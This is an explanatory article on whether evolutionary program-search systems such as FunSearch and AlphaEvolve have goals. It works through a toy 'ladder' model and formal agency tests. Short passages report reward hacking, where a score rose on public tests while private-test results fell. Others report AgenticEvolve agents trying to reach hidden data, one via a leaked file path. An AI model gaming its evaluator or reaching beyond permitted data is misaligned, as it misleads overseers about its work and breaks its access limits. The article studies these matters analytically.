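# Testing Evolutionary Program Search for Goal-Directedness: Is the Loop an Agent, Is the Language Model, or Is Neither?

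## How evolutionary program search works and what it means to have a goal

Evolutionary program search is a method for finding computer programs that do well on a task whose best solution nobody knows. A large language model writes variations on existing programs, an automatic procedure runs and scores each one, and a selection rule feeds the better ones back to the model. Mathematicians have used the method to construct objects that beat previous records, and engineers have used it to speed up code that experts had already tuned.

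People in the field call such systems agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "evolutionary coding agent" as a task with an executable evaluator, a stock of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a search procedure that selects what to use in the next round. A machine could have all those parts without having any goal. In philosophy and the theory of AI safety, "agent" usually means a system that acts as it does because of what its actions will bring about. It is much less clear whether program search contains an agent in this sense, and where in the system that agent would be.

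The *proposer* is the language model that writes new programs from a prompt. It is *frozen* if its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change during the search. The *scorer* is the fixed procedure that gives each program a number. The *selector* is the rule that uses those numbers to decide which programs to keep and which to include in the proposer's later prompts. The *evolved program* is the program the search returns at the end. The *loop* is the whole process run over many steps, including the stored programs.

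### One cycle of the loop

FunSearch, built by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, is a good system to learn on because its parts are simple. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried it on the cap set problem, among others. The problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values per coordinate, such that no three of the points lie on a line. The researchers supply a scorer and a skeleton program. The skeleton builds a set greedily, at each step adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The search changes only one short function, which assigns each point its priority and initially returns the same constant for every point.

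In each cycle, the selector picks two programs from the database, favoring high scorers. The system builds a prompt that lists the lower-scoring function as v0, the higher-scoring one as v1, and then the header of a function v2 with no body. The proposer writes the body and does nothing else in the cycle. The scorer then runs the skeleton with the new function for each dimension of interest and combines the sizes of the resulting sets into one score, such as their mean. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid set, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds the program and its score to the database, and later prompts can use it.

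FunSearch stores every valid program, however poor, so the selecting happens when the system draws programs for a prompt. It groups programs that score identically on all inputs into clusters and picks cluster i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the cluster's score and T, the temperature, sets how much scores count. At T = 1, a cluster that leads another by one point comes up e times as often, or about 2.7 times. At T = 0.5 the ratio is e², about 7.4. The temperature falls as programs accumulate and periodically jumps back to its starting value. Within a cluster, shorter programs come up more often. Other set-ups select at the point of entry: Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, describe a loop in which only top-ranking correct programs return to the database. In both arrangements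 the selector is ordinary code that compares numbers.

A search that always built on its current best program could easily get stuck with near copies of it. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

### From FunSearch to a commercial service

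The FunSearch paper appeared online in December 2023 and in the January 2024 issue of *Nature*. Its best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. The proposer was Codey, a frozen Google model for writing code, and the results took on the order of a million samples. Only four of 140 runs on that problem found the set, so success depended partly on luck. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated data with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 3.79 percent more for the common "best fit" rule.

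In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced FunSearch's successor, a system that evolves whole code files. The white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) and submitted to a preprint server that June, describes how the two systems differ. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models and evolved ten or twenty lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from stronger models (a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro) and can evolve hundreds of lines. A FunSearch prompt contains only earlier programs, in an order that shows which did better, whereas an AlphaEvolve prompt can also include their scores, instructions and background reading. This is a large difference for anyone asking whether the proposer responds to the score.

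AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. It also produced a scheduling formula that, by Google's measurements, recovers on average 0.7 percent of the computing capacity of the company's data centers. A follow-up paper, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), tested the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

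Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reported in July that Google had opened the service beyond its private preview, where customers had tried it in logistics, semiconductors, genomics, financial services and computing research. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the customer brings working code that needs to perform better by some measure and writes the scorer. Google Cloud provides the language models, the program database, the component that builds prompts and the logic connecting them. The parts of the loop therefore come from two organizations, and the customer decides what counts as success even though Google Cloud runs the search.

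In one ordinary use, Gorantala and colleagues searched for faster code for computing on encrypted data. They scored each candidate by its negative running time on the actual chips, so that faster code scored higher, and rejected any candidate that failed correctness tests. Within 24 hours the search had cut one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A human programmer reviews the best program before it goes into the library. Open-source versions include OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, whose developers complain that AlphaEvolve's closed code makes its results hard to reproduce.

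### Why it is hard to say what has the goal

Georgiev and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve to hill-climbing, which starts anywhere, makes small changes, and keeps the ones that raise the score. AlphaEvolve searches over programs rather than over the mathematical objects that the programs build. An observer who saw only the scores would naturally conclude that something was trying to raise them.

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each across four such systems and found that the typical run makes a large gain and then plateaus. Most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The line of descent from the starting program to the final one had a median length of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. About 30 percent of the lines of code the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.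 A rising best score is weak evidence of a goal in any case, because the best score can never fall in a loop that keeps its best program, even if the proposer writes at random.

None of the loop's parts is an obvious place to locate a goal, either. Novikov and colleagues write AlphaEvolve's central loop in six lines of code. A simple scorer takes in a program, outputs a number, and does nothing more with it. AlphaEvolve also lets users add a language model's grades to the score, for qualities such as simplicity, which makes the scorer's status less clear. The selector turns the scores into probabilities. The proposer is by far the most sophisticated component, but it handles one prompt at a time and carries nothing over to the next unless the designers give it a memory or retrain it during the search.

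Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who built FunSearch, describe its proposer in two ways. In one passage they put it in charge of coming up with improvements, and in another they call it "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". The first description suits something that works toward a better score, while the second suits a generator of variety that might behave in much the same way whatever the scorer rewarded.

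Experiments that remove or replace one part of the system measure how much that part contributes to the score. They do not show whether it has a goal, because a part can be indispensable without having one, as the electricity supply is. When Novikov and colleagues gave the proposer the same starting program every time, instead of the results of earlier rounds, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tried. When they replaced the mixture of models with a single small one, it did worse on matrix multiplication, the problem where they tested this. FunSearch, by contrast, was not very sensitive to the choice of model. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a fairly simple problem, and never reached the most elaborate constructions on a harder one.

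### What it means to have a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in describing agents as systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", and turns this idea into a formal causal definition. It illustrates the idea with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximize profit, and if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something else. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Both are well suited to an outcome, but only the firm is suited to it *because* of the outcome.

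A goal is an outcome that helps explain a system's behavior, as profit helps explain the firm's price. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behavior is organized around bringing about such an outcome. Different tests make this definition precise in different ways, so calling something an agent means little unless we say which test it has passed.

The scorer defines what counts as a high score, but this doesn't establish that anything in the loop is directed at high scores, which is the question at issue. What the user wants is also distinct from the score. Gorantala and colleagues wanted fast encryption code that works, and they added correctness tests partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score without doing the job. Pelleriti and colleagues saw a similar mismatch on a programming-contest problem, where ShinkaEvolve's score rose on the public tests while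 its result on the private tests, which decide the contest, fell by 1,610 rating points.

The goal could belong to the loop, the proposer, the selector or the evolved program. The loop is a candidate because improvements build on one another only there, the proposer because only it writes anything new, and the selector because it acts directly on the scores. The evolved program is the candidate that most resembles the rock. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula is a few lines of arithmetic on processor and memory use, and it would stay the same if Google's workloads changed. A thermostat is similar. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created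 it is.

They do not discuss program search, and a rock is an imperfect comparison for an evolved program. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, the program that AlphaEvolve evolves is itself a search procedure, with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best mathematical object it can.

Theorists have proposed many tests for whether a system has a goal, and the ones relevant to program search fall into four families. In prediction tests, researchers check whether assuming that the system pursues some goal predicts its behavior better than a rival assumption, such as random choice. In intervention tests, they change how the world responds to the system's actions, or what counts as success, and check whether the system's behavior adapts. Measures of optimization power are based on how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the system reached. In robustness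 tests, researchers disturb the system's progress toward a target and check whether it returns to the same target.

These tests can disagree about the same object. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed one prediction-style definition in 2018. Kenton and colleagues object that it looks only at what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if an agent model fits the rock's behavior well. No published study seems to have applied any of the four tests to a program-search loop, so a verdict on the loop has to go beyond what the cited papers claim. It is easiest to reach one for a case small enough to calculate by hand, such as the ladder, a row of sixteen programs.

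## Choosing the system, the variables and the changes to test

Anyone testing a program-search system for a goal first has to decide where the system ends, what counts as its output, what it can observe, which goals to consider, and what the tester can change. Any of these decisions can turn a pass into a fail. The ladder shows how, because every figure in it follows from a few stated rules. It is an invented example that none of the cited papers uses.

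### The ladder

Sixteen programs, numbered 0 to 15, are arranged in a row. Scorer A scores each program by its number, so program 15 is the best. Scorer B uses 15 minus the number, so program 0 is the best. Each run starts from the worst program under the scorer in use. At each step the proposer offers a neighbor of the current program, and the selector keeps it only if it scores higher than the current program. The starting program has only one neighbor, so an offer in the other direction wastes the step.

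The test compares three proposers. The blind proposer offers the upper neighbor (the one with the larger number) half the time and the lower neighbor otherwise. The fixed-habit proposer offers the upper neighbor 80 percent of the time under either scorer. The score-reading proposer offers whichever neighbor scores better 80 percent of the time.

Since the selector never accepts a worse program, a run can only advance or stand still. Let p be the chance that the proposer offers the better neighbor, and m the expected number of steps it takes to advance by one program. One step always passes, and with probability 1 − p the run is still where it was, so

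m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

The best program is 15 advances away from the worst, so the expected length of a run is 15/p.

| Proposer | p under A | Steps under A | p under B | Steps under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Fixed-habit | 0.8 | 18.75 | 0.2 | 75 |
| Score-reading | 0.8 | 18.75 | 0.8 | 18.75 |

All three loops eventually reach the best program under both scorers, differing only in how long they take. Reaching it depends on the selector, because without it the loop with the blind proposer would move from program to program regardless of their scores.

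The ladder keeps one current program, whereas real systems keep a population and choose among its members. Its space is tiny, and half of all blind changes are improvements, whereas a random edit to real code usually breaks it. It also has no local optima, meaning programs that beat all their neighbors without being the best overall. The ladder's selector would get permanently stuck at one of these, while FunSearch's islands help a search escape them. The small space and the lack of local optima both make the blind proposer look more effective than it would be on real code. The 80 percent figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured them on a language model.

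### How the choices change the verdict

Suppose a tester says that a system pursues high scores if its output changes when the scorer is reversed, and applies this test to the ladder with the blind proposer. The result depends on which part of the machine the tester counts as the system. The loop passes because it ends at program 15 under scorer A and at program 0 under scorer B, but the proposer fails because it offers each neighbor half the time under both.

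The tester also has to decide whether the scorer is part of the loop or part of its environment. If it is part of the loop, switching from A to B replaces part of the system, and a critic could say that the tester has built a second system with a different goal. If it is part of the environment, the same switch is a change in the environment, and the loop adapts to it.

The choice of output matters just as much. Single offers, observed under both scorers, show the difference between the proposers. The returned program doesn't, because all three loops return the best program if they run long enough. The choice of output must therefore include how long the loop runs. After 20 steps, a fixed-habit loop has reached the best program in about 80 percent of runs under A, but has moved an average of four places out of fifteen under B. This loop looks directed at large numbers if it is stopped at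 that point, and at high scores if it runs without a limit.

The score-reading proposer can respond to a change in the scorer only if its prompt shows the scores, or at least lists the programs in order of score, as FunSearch's prompts do. If the tester reverses the scorer but the prompt still ranks the programs the old way, the proposer will keep offering larger numbers, and the test won't show what the proposer would do with an accurate prompt.

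Kenton and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of change. In their example, a mouse repeatedly chooses between two squares, one of which probably holds cheese. Moving the cheese for one trial, after the mouse has settled into a routine, changes a *value*, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing where the cheese usually is, across all trials, changes a *mechanism*, which the mouse can learn. On the ladder, reporting one false score changes a value, while replacing scorer A with scorer B for whole runs changes a mechanism.

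The result also depends on which candidate goals the tester lists. Under scorer A, the fixed-habit proposer's behavior fits "high scores" and "large numbers" equally well, so a tester who has listed only "high scores" will credit the proposer with pursuing that goal. Under scorer B, the proposer still offers the larger number 80 percent of the time, so only "large numbers" still fits.

Under A, the fixed-habit and score-reading proposers follow the same probabilities at every step, so a tester who can't change the scorer can't tell them apart. An AlphaEvolve customer writes the scorer and so could change it, but someone reading the log of a finished run could not. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behavior can mislead about what happens inside a system, and argues for defining agency by the mechanisms that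 produce the behavior. It also notes that the boundary between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another, as a proposer sits inside a loop.

### Why every test needs a frame

The method of Kenton and colleagues uses experimental results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. It needs a list of variables to start from, so the experimenter still has to choose the boundary and the variables. The labels it assigns depend on what is in the list.

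They illustrate this with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. A modeler who includes all three finds that the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale, so the blueprint is the decision and correctness is its goal. A modeler who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer would have been different, and labels the thermometer as the decision. A modeler who leaves out correctness finds that the blueprint is directed at a certain kind of thermometer, which now counts as the goal. None of these modelers has made a mistake. Leaving out the blueprint changes what the rule for the thermometer describes, from how a blueprint becomes a product to which thermometers get made at all, so the rule now includes the designer's choice.

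The same thing happens on the ladder. Someone who records only the returned program and its score will find that the program changes with the scorer, and will probably label it a decision even if the proposer is blind. Someone who also records each offer will find that the rule for making offers never changed. Kenton and colleagues say the level of detail may affect whether a modeler discovers agents. In a learning system with an actor and a critic, they find two agents using a detailed model and one using a coarser model.

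They do advise that a modeler should know how to measure and set each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. For program search, these conditions exclude some tempting choices but still allow many different lists of variables. "How good the proposer's idea was" can't be a variable, because nobody knows how to set it. The current score and the best score so far can't both be on the list, since a current score of 12 rules out a best score of 9.

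Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They build on a definition from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), which they present as four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not supply.

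- **Boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. A boundary around a neural network could likewise include its random-number generator or leave it out. Without its random numbers, the ladder's blind proposer has nothing left to choose with.
- **Source of action.** Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that the choice of variables decides where a causal model locates the decision.
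- **Goal.** Any system with outputs can be described as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior whatever. The tester therefore needs some further principle to exclude empty goals, such as a preference for simple ones.
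- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs adapts if any change in output counts, and doesn't if only a change in the rule counts.

The last condition is the most disputable for a frozen proposer. The score-reading proposer mostly offers larger numbers under A and smaller ones under B, but it follows a single rule that never changes. Whether it adapts depends on whether the tester meant a change in its output or a change in its rule.

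If each of the four conditions needs an outside commitment, then so does their combination. This argument is fairly convincing but purely philosophical, since Abel and colleagues provide neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their claims also mostly concern "many" or "nearly all" systems, so it doesn't follow that every verdict changes with the frame. A system that fails at least one condition in every frame worth considering is not an agent in any of them.

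The verdicts can be right or wrong even though they depend on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too, and a speed camera can still give a wrong reading. Once a tester has fixed the frame, anyone can check whether the blind proposer's offers are fifty-fifty. This doesn't settle how to choose among frames. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide a principle, but they don't work one out.

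*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises an objection to letting observers draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. If this takes an outside agent, then something must separate that agent from its own surroundings, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for a theory of what makes something an agent. It matters less for a test, which needs a definite boundary but doesn't need to show that the tester is an agent. The paper covers how a system could initiate its own actions but not how it might determine its own boundary, so it doesn't provide a boundary for a program search.

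A sensible tester will therefore state the frame, then change it and check which verdicts stay the same. On the ladder, this means testing the proposer and the loop separately and running every test under both scorers. The single offer counts as the proposer's output and the returned program as the loop's.

### Where real designs put the boundary

In the best-known systems, the proposer has a clear boundary. By default, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve request each candidate from the model in a single call and give it no tools for running code, as Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticEvolve*. The proposer receives evidence about how the programs behave only through the official evaluations.

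Even these simple designs raise questions about what to call the proposer and the scorer. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible without letting any three rows and three columns cross entirely in ones. They picked the proposer at random, at first using Gemini 2.0 Flash 60 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the rest. By the third phase, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash 40 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 the rest. A tester could call this one proposer with a random component, or several proposers that take turns.

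Their scorer is not quite fixed either. It doubles the points for a valid grid that ties the best result so far and quadruples them for one that beats it. A grid with 116 ones would earn 464 points for setting a record but 232 for equaling it, so the same program can score differently at different times. The scorer counts as fixed only if the tester treats the current record as one of its inputs.

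AgenticEvolve, the system that Peng and colleagues built, gives the proposer part of the selector's job. A language-model agent runs each island and keeps one conversation going throughout the search. If the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older parts. The agent edits a program and can write and run up to ten experiments of its own before submitting the program for official evaluation. An archive stores every submission. The software shows the agent the best programs of different kinds, and occasionally some from neighboring islands, but the agent chooses which to build on.

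In one run on bin packing, a task FunSearch was also applied to, the agent acting as proposer carried out a small search, with its own candidates and scores, before submitting a program. It generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58 percent of the wasted space was in bins with too little room for any further item. It then devised a new packing rule and tuned it on those sequences. On the official test, the program reduced the excess over a theoretical lower bound on the number of bins from 6.55 to 5.39 percent. A tester who counts official evaluations would record the whole search as one step.

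Peng and colleagues measured what the experiments contribute by comparing AgenticEvolve with an otherwise identical version that could not run them. They used bin packing and a factory-scheduling task, with three language models and five runs for each combination. On bin packing, the average excess over the lower bound was 3.4 to 4.5 percent with experiments and 5.5 to 6.3 percent without them, depending on the model. The full system's programs also did better on new instances of both tasks.

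The version without experiments was not significantly different from OpenEvolve on either task. This suggests that a long memory and a free choice of which program to build on don't help much by themselves, although with only five runs per group the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. The main result is harder to interpret because the experiments made each run several times as expensive, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the version without experiments would catch up on the same budget. On twelve equation-discovery problems, however, the full system was cheaper, recovering the structure of eleven equations with 316 submissions, while the version without experiments recovered six with 3,988. Each method had one run per problem.

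Reversing the scorer cleanly is harder in a system like AgenticEvolve, whose instructions tell the agent how the evaluator defines fitness and that higher is better. A tester who reverses the scorer must also decide whether to rewrite the instructions. If the instructions stay the same, the agent has to choose between what it was told and what the scores show, which is a different test from one in which the two agree.

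The tester also can't assume that the agent observes only what the designers intended. Peng and colleagues used access rules and later audits, rather than a sealed environment, to keep the agents away from hidden data. In an earlier run of the version without experiments, a candidate program found the training data using a file path from an error message. In the final runs, agents still tried to reach hidden data, but the audit found that none had succeeded.

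In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) changed the proposer in another way, by retraining it during the search. At each of 50 steps, their system, TTT-Discover, generates 512 candidates with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It stores the candidates with their scores and adjusts the model's weights to make the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. A candidate with score R counts in proportion to exp(βR), so a larger β concentrates the training on the few best candidates.

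TTT-Discover's designers chose its training method because the search has to produce only one outstanding program. A proposer with a very low average score still succeeds if it beats the record once. If a tester checks only for the goal of a high average score, TTT-Discover could do badly on the test because it is working as intended.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on a contest to write fast code for a graphics processor. The full system's best program ran in 1,203 microseconds. With the model's weights frozen but stored programs still reused, the best time was 2,061 microseconds. With training but no reuse it was 5,274, and with neither it was 5,352. Training made a large difference only when the system could also build on stored programs, so defining the system as the model alone would leave out much of what produces the result. Each figure is the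 best result from a single run, and they acknowledge that further tuning might help the weaker versions.

If the proposer keeps learning, the tester has to say whether the system is the model at one moment or the model together with its training. At any one step the model is a fixed rule, and training changes that rule as scores come in. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as they treat the thermostat. On their definition, the training process is an agent, but the fixed rule it produces usually isn't.

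On the ladder, a learning proposer might start out blind and gradually learn to offer the upper neighbor 80 percent of the time under scorer A. If the tester then switched to scorer B, the proposer would at first behave like the fixed-habit one and make a useful offer only one time in five. After enough retraining it would behave like the score-reading one, so the result would depend on how long the test ran.

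Other designs from October 2026 place the learning in different parts of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model to suggest changes and uses a separate, frozen model to write the code, so only part of the proposer learns. *HarnessTTT* (2026) classifies systems by whether they change the model's weights, the software around the model (its "harness"), or both.

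A proposer can learn during a run without any change to its weights. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) presents a method that keeps the weights fixed and revises a memory during the search. Across two search frameworks, three models and five tasks, this method found better solutions than retraining the weights did. It also needed over 80 percent less computation on the three tasks where the researchers made that comparison. A proposer with frozen weights and a growing memory may act quite differently late in a run than it did at the start. A tester will see this learning only if the system under test includes the memory.

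## Comparing an agent explanation with a mechanical one

People predict a falling stone's path from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, a way of explaining behavior that Daniel Dennett calls the *physical stance*. To predict a chess player's next move, they take what he calls the *intentional stance*. They treat her as a rational agent and ask what someone with her beliefs and desires would do. On Dennett's view, the intentional stance is appropriate for anything whose behavior it predicts well.

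People have long disagreed about whether anyone should take this stance toward software. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) accepts that a calculator or a compiler has no goals beyond its operator's. He thinks newer systems are different, because when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. A program-search loop has something in common with both kinds of software, since it contains a language model but the code around the model is simpler than a compiler's.

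### Turning the stances into probabilities

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from three of Dennett's examples. A stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach the ground, because that goal doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits the third example, a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

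They then turn the comparison into a calculation. It begins with a record of what a system observed and did. A *device* explanation is a rule that goes straight from this history to probabilities for the next action. An *agent* explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. An observer rarely knows in advance which device or goal to consider, so the calculation averages over many of each. If device d gives the recorded actions the probability L_d, and the observer gave that device the weight w_d beforehand, then the device explanation as a whole gives the record the probability

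M_d = Σ_d w_d L_d.

The agent explanation gives M_g = Σ_u w_u L_u, where the sum runs over goals u. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two explanations, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Agents make mistakes, so the model assumes that the system takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, the model averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose the system has n possible actions, exactly one is best at each step, and it took the best one k times out of T. The average is then

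L_u = (1/(n − 1))^(T−k) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

The device model sorts the steps into *contexts*, such as "facing a wall, having just moved left", and allows different action probabilities in each. Averaging over all possible probabilities, a context contributes the factor

(n − 1)! · T_1! · … · T_n! / (T_c + n − 1)!,

where T_i counts how often the system took action i in that context and T_c is the number of steps spent there. The factors for all the contexts are multiplied together.

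Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent model had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device model had 24 contexts, since the triangle could face any of six kinds of cell after any of four moves. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each explanation's likelihood, so a lower number means a better fit.

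| Path | Device | Agent | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

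On the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent explanation still scored better because the balloon was hard to reach. The path that switched from one balloon to another needed a model in which the goal can change along the way. With one fixed goal, the agent figure was 92.14, and the device explanation would have scored better. The result was least certain for the random path, where the probability of "device" was 0.92.

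These results show that the formulas behave sensibly on paths the experimenters laid out by hand. They are weaker evidence about systems whose goals nobody knows. For instance, the wall-turner looks a little as if it wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not on the list of goals.

### The test on the ladder

The ladder figures apply Orseau and colleagues' formulas to a case they didn't consider. The system is the proposer, and its two actions are to offer the upper or the lower neighbor. The records are typical ones, in which an 80 percent habit appears as exactly 8 offers out of 10.

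Suppose a proposer makes 10 offers under scorer A, and 8 of them are for the better-scoring program. The fixed-habit and score-reading proposers both produce this record. With a single context, the device likelihood is 1! · 8! · 2! / 11! = 1/495. For the goal "high score", the agent likelihood is 1/(11 · C(10, 8)) = 1/(11 · 45), which is also 1/495. The probability of "agent" is therefore exactly 0.5. More data of this kind won't help, because with two actions and one context the two formulas give the same value for every T and k.

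Now add 10 offers under scorer B, and let the device model know which scorer is in force, so that it has two contexts. The score-reading proposer offers the better program 8 times out of 10 again. The fixed-habit proposer goes on offering the larger number, so only 2 of its 10 new offers are for the better program. The device likelihood is the same for both:

1/495 × 1/495 = 1/245,025.

The agent model has the goals "high score" and "low score", with equal weight. The score-reading proposer has made 16 of its 20 offers in the direction of high scores, so the likelihood is 1/(21 · C(20, 16)) = 1/101,745. The fixed-habit proposer has made 10 of 20, which gives 1/(21 · C(20, 10)) = 1/3,879,876. In each case "low score" has the same likelihood as "high score", so averaging the two changes nothing. Bayes' rule gives

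score-reading: 245,025 / (245,025 + 101,745) = 0.71

fixed-habit: 245,025 / (245,025 + 3,879,876) = 0.06.

The agent explanation does well for the score-reading proposer because it uses one error rate for both scorers, while the device explanation needs a separate probability for each. The advantage grows slowly with more data. With 100 offers per scorer in the same proportions, the 0.71 rises to 0.88.

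"High score" and "low score" tie because the error rate ε can be anything up to 1. Something that wants low scores but errs 80 percent of the time acts exactly like something that wants high scores and errs 20 percent of the time. A tester can break the tie by capping ε at one half. "High score" then gets over 99 percent of the two goals' combined probability, and the probability of "agent" stays at 0.71.

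Suppose the tester also lists "high number" and "low number", giving all four goals equal weight. For the score-reading proposer, the number goals fit 10 offers out of 20, so the average likelihood is ½(1/101,745 + 1/3,879,876), or about 1/198,000, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.55. For the fixed-habit proposer, the number goals fit 16 offers out of 20 and the score goals fit 10, so the average likelihood is the same and the probability of "agent" rises to 0.55. The test results now differ only in the inferred goal, which is a high score for the score-reading proposer and a high number for the fixed-habit proposer.

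It seems wrong that a fixed habit should gain so much from a longer list of goals. This happens partly because the device model always fits a separate probability for each scorer, even when the proposer ignores the scorer. In the last column of the table, half of the device weight goes to a simpler device with one probability for both scorers.

| Proposer | Two score goals | Score and number goals | Same goals, with a simpler device added |
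|---|---|---|---|
| Score-reading | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Fixed-habit | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Blind | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

With the simpler device, the test again distinguishes the fixed-habit proposer from the score-reading one. But it still leans toward classifying the blind proposer, which only tosses a coin, as an agent, because an agent with an error rate of one half is a very compact description of a coin toss. A tester who reports the probability of "agent" should therefore also report the inferred error rate, and should not attribute a goal to a system that misses it half the time.

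### Two objections

Kenton and colleagues interpret the test in terms of compression, so a system is an agent if naming a goal gives a shorter description of its behavior. One of their objections is that this can't work when a system has very few possible behaviors. The description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that no goal could shorten it. The ladder under scorer A is an example, since the test gives 0.5 however long the record is. Testing under both scorers helps somewhat, because a goal can then summarize a pattern across situations. But 0.71 after 20 offers is hardly decisive, and on a problem this small the choice of device model can matter as much as the data.

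Their other objection is that something like the rock in the pipe, which suits an outcome only by accident, could pass the test. The fixed-habit proposer is an example under scorer A. Varying the scorer answers this objection if the tester has a particular goal in mind, because the habit no longer suits the outcome under B and the case for "high score" falls to 0.06. But a proposer could still pass as an agent with *some* goal, because a tester can always add one that matches the habit. Varying the scorer can't expose "high number" as an accident, since reversing the scores doesn't change the programs' numbers. The tester would have to renumber the programs as well.

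### Is "it seeks a high score" shorter than the loop's code?

The loop's output is the program it returns, which is one of 16. Suppose each loop runs to the end once under each scorer, returning program 15 under A and program 0 under B. The goal "high score" predicts both results, so its likelihood is 1/3. Each number goal predicts one result and has a likelihood of 1/90, while "low score" predicts neither and has a likelihood of 1/675. The average over the four goals is about 0.089. A device model that is given only the scorer in force assigns each result a probability of 1/16, or 1/256 for the pair. The probability of "agent" is then 0.96 for all three proposers, including the blind one.

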